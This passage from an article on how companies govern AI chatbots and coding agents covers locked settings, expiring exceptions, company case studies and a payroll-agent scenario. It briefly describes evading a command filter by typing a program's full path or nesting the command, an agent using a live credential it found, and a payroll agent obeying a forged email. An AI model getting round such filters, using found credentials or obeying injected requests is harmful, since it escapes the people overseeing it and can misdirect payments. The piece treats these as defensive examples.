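Even a locked rule can be too narrow. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* gives the example of a rule against curl, a command that fetches web addresses. The rule blocks the command in its usual form, but misses it if the agent types the program's full location on the disk or puts the command inside another one. IBM's researchers got past a bug-fixing agent's command filter in a similar way. Anthropic advises administrators who want to control network access to use a sandbox with a list of approved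 sites.

If a company locks an agent's default settings and discards, without replacing, the rules that developers wrote to reduce permission prompts, the prompts return. Developers may then install a different agent that the settings do not cover, which brings back the problem the locked defaults were meant to solve. The company therefore has to write its own list of permitted commands, or use a classifier such as auto mode to approve routine actions.

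Some requests will not fit the rules, so the company also needs exceptions, each with an end date. For example, a developer who has to test an agent on a live system for a week could get a credential that expires after a week, so nobody has to remember to remove the access. If several people ask for the same exception, the company probably needs to change the default.

Each step saves some time and costs some:

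| Step | Delay it removes | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Register with named owners | Finding out who runs an agent during an incident; repeat reviews of a tool that another department already uses | A few minutes per agent, and regular checks against what is running |
| Review matched to risk, with a deadline | Weeks of waiting for most requests | A longer review for the few riskiest tools |
| Pre-approved uses | The whole wait | Writing the list and keeping it current |
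| Defaults that users cannot loosen | Setting up permissions on each machine, and most prompts if the permitted list is good | A request to an administrator when the list lacks something |
| Exceptions that expire | Waiting for a full review before urgent work | Renewing an exception that is still needed |

The approach adds work mostly for the security team and the administrators and saves work mostly for other employees, which is why it might reduce workarounds. For the same reason, the six-week queue may return if a company adopts the rules without giving the security team more time.

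### Companies that have tried parts of this

O2, a telecommunications company in the Czech Republic, concentrates on providing a good substitute, as its director of AI transformation, Petr Hirš, explains in the Hospodářské noviny interview *Bez vlastní strategie pro AI se firmy neobejdou*. Its O2 Sandbox service gives employees GPT, Gemini, Claude and other models in one place, on terms that keep company data out of model training. (Despite its name, the service is not a software sandbox, which is an isolated environment.) Staff may pay for their own AI tools but may not use company data in them.

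Hirš says this leaves employees with very little reason to pay for their own tool. That seems likely, since a common complaint among CSIRO's operators was that Copilot lacked something ChatGPT had. He considers training necessary but insufficient, and wants people to be told quickly when they make a mistake. He is more cautious about agents, recommending strict permissions, limits on how often they can act and, ideally, the owner's approval before they write or delete data. He gives no figures on how many employees used unapproved tools before or after O2 Sandbox became available.

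Vodafone's Czech business wrote its rules on security, ethics and data before it built specific uses of AI. CzechCrunch's *Pokud zaměstnanci odmítají AI, prohrají* reports that practically all of its roughly 2,500 employees can use Microsoft Copilot, and that about a third do so every day. A board drawn from several departments checks that uses follow the rules, and each department has a colleague who helps others with AI. The daily figure doesn't show whether the other two-thirds use Copilot less often, use other AI tools or use no AI, and each of these would affect security very differently.

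Garner Health, a US healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February and connected it to the systems that hold its sales, support and analytics data, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic. Garner later used managed settings to make auto mode the default for everybody. Before that, its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, had to maintain lists of approved commands by hand. He says the company is confident in the arrangement because it has standard workflows and records what agents do, and that letting everybody build their own workflows without such records would be "very dangerous".

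Users may be able to loosen Garner's default. Vorwerck writes that teams working on the company's core intellectual property learned to make the classifier more or less permissive for their own work. Magnussen tightened his own settings so that Claude must ask him before sending messages to other people. Letting teams adjust a shared default in both directions gives them more flexibility than a fixed one, but the company can be less sure what any one agent is allowed to do.

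Two other companies in Vorwerck's account had staff who disliked approval prompts. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built his own substitute. A small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions, and the rest went to a person through Slack. Nuro considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permissions entirely. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because prompt fatigue was pushing engineers toward bypass mode. Gusto also sends its agents' MCP traffic through a gateway that limits which tools they can use. One Gusto engineer still leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on live infrastructure.

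None of these accounts includes data showing whether the approach works, such as the share of staff using unapproved tools or of sessions in bypass mode, before and after the change. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and Anthropic says that auto mode users on company plans submit about 25 percent more code changes. These figures concern speed, and people who choose auto mode may already have been more productive. Anthropic also selected the customers and had a product to promote.

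Gusto could probably answer part of the question with little effort. It already analyses session transcripts, so if those record the permission mode, it could count the sessions run in bypass mode each month before and after the change. O2 and Vodafone would need an anonymous survey.

### Three cases

Whether a company should block an AI tool or offer a safe version depends largely on how sensitive the data is, whether the company can undo the harm, whether it can offer a usable substitute, and whether it can enforce a block.

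| Case | Sensitivity of data | Reversibility | Usable substitute | Ability to enforce a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Depends on what staff paste; anything from a slogan to a customer list | Poor: nobody can recall text once it is sent | Good: a company chatbot does the same work | Weak: staff have phones and home computers |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | Moderate: source code and test data | Good: programmers can restore earlier versions, as long as the network limits hold | Good: an approved agent with central settings | Moderate: strong on managed laptops, weaker against home-made agents |
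| Agent with write access to payroll | High: salaries, bank details and addresses | Poor: the bank may not recover a payment sent to a thief | Good: an agent that only drafts changes, which a clerk then enters | Strong: the company controls every payroll login |

The company should offer its own version of the public chatbot before blocking the public one. It could not enforce a block on employees' phones, although the difficulty of undoing a leak is an argument for one. Once the company version works well, blocking the public ones on company laptops barely inconveniences staff and catches careless use. If the company cannot afford licences for everybody, it should at least tell the rest which data they must never paste into a public chatbot. A company whose staff handle medical records might reasonably block public chatbots before its own is ready, and accept that some people will get around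 the block.

The company should allow the coding agent, with central settings that turn off bypass mode and a sandbox that limits its network access. Errors inside the sandbox would waste an afternoon at most. This advice assumes the sandbox is complete. If the agent can find a credential for a live system, as a coding agent did at PocketOS, the company should treat it like the payroll agent. A developer who wants the agent to work on a live system would need an exception with an end date.

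A company should block a payroll agent's write access but let it read requests and prepare changes for a clerk to approve. An attacker could email the payroll department in an employee's name, asking it to pay the next salary into a new account. An agent with write access might comply, and the employee would find out on payday. A clerk can make the same mistake, but can also telephone the employee before changing anything. Having the agent prepare the changes would save much of the typing, and the clerk could still make that call. At a mid-sized company, the clerk would see perhaps a few dozen changes a month, with the old and new account numbers side by side, which is much easier than approving a long run of shell commands.

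A company can enforce a block on the payroll agent only if agents can't use the clerk's own login. Refusing to create an account for an agent achieves little if the clerk opens the payroll system in an AI browser, which could then make any change the clerk can. The company would need to keep AI browsers off payroll computers, whatever it decides about them elsewhere. This is somewhat less convenient for payroll staff, but Gartner's advice still holds for them.
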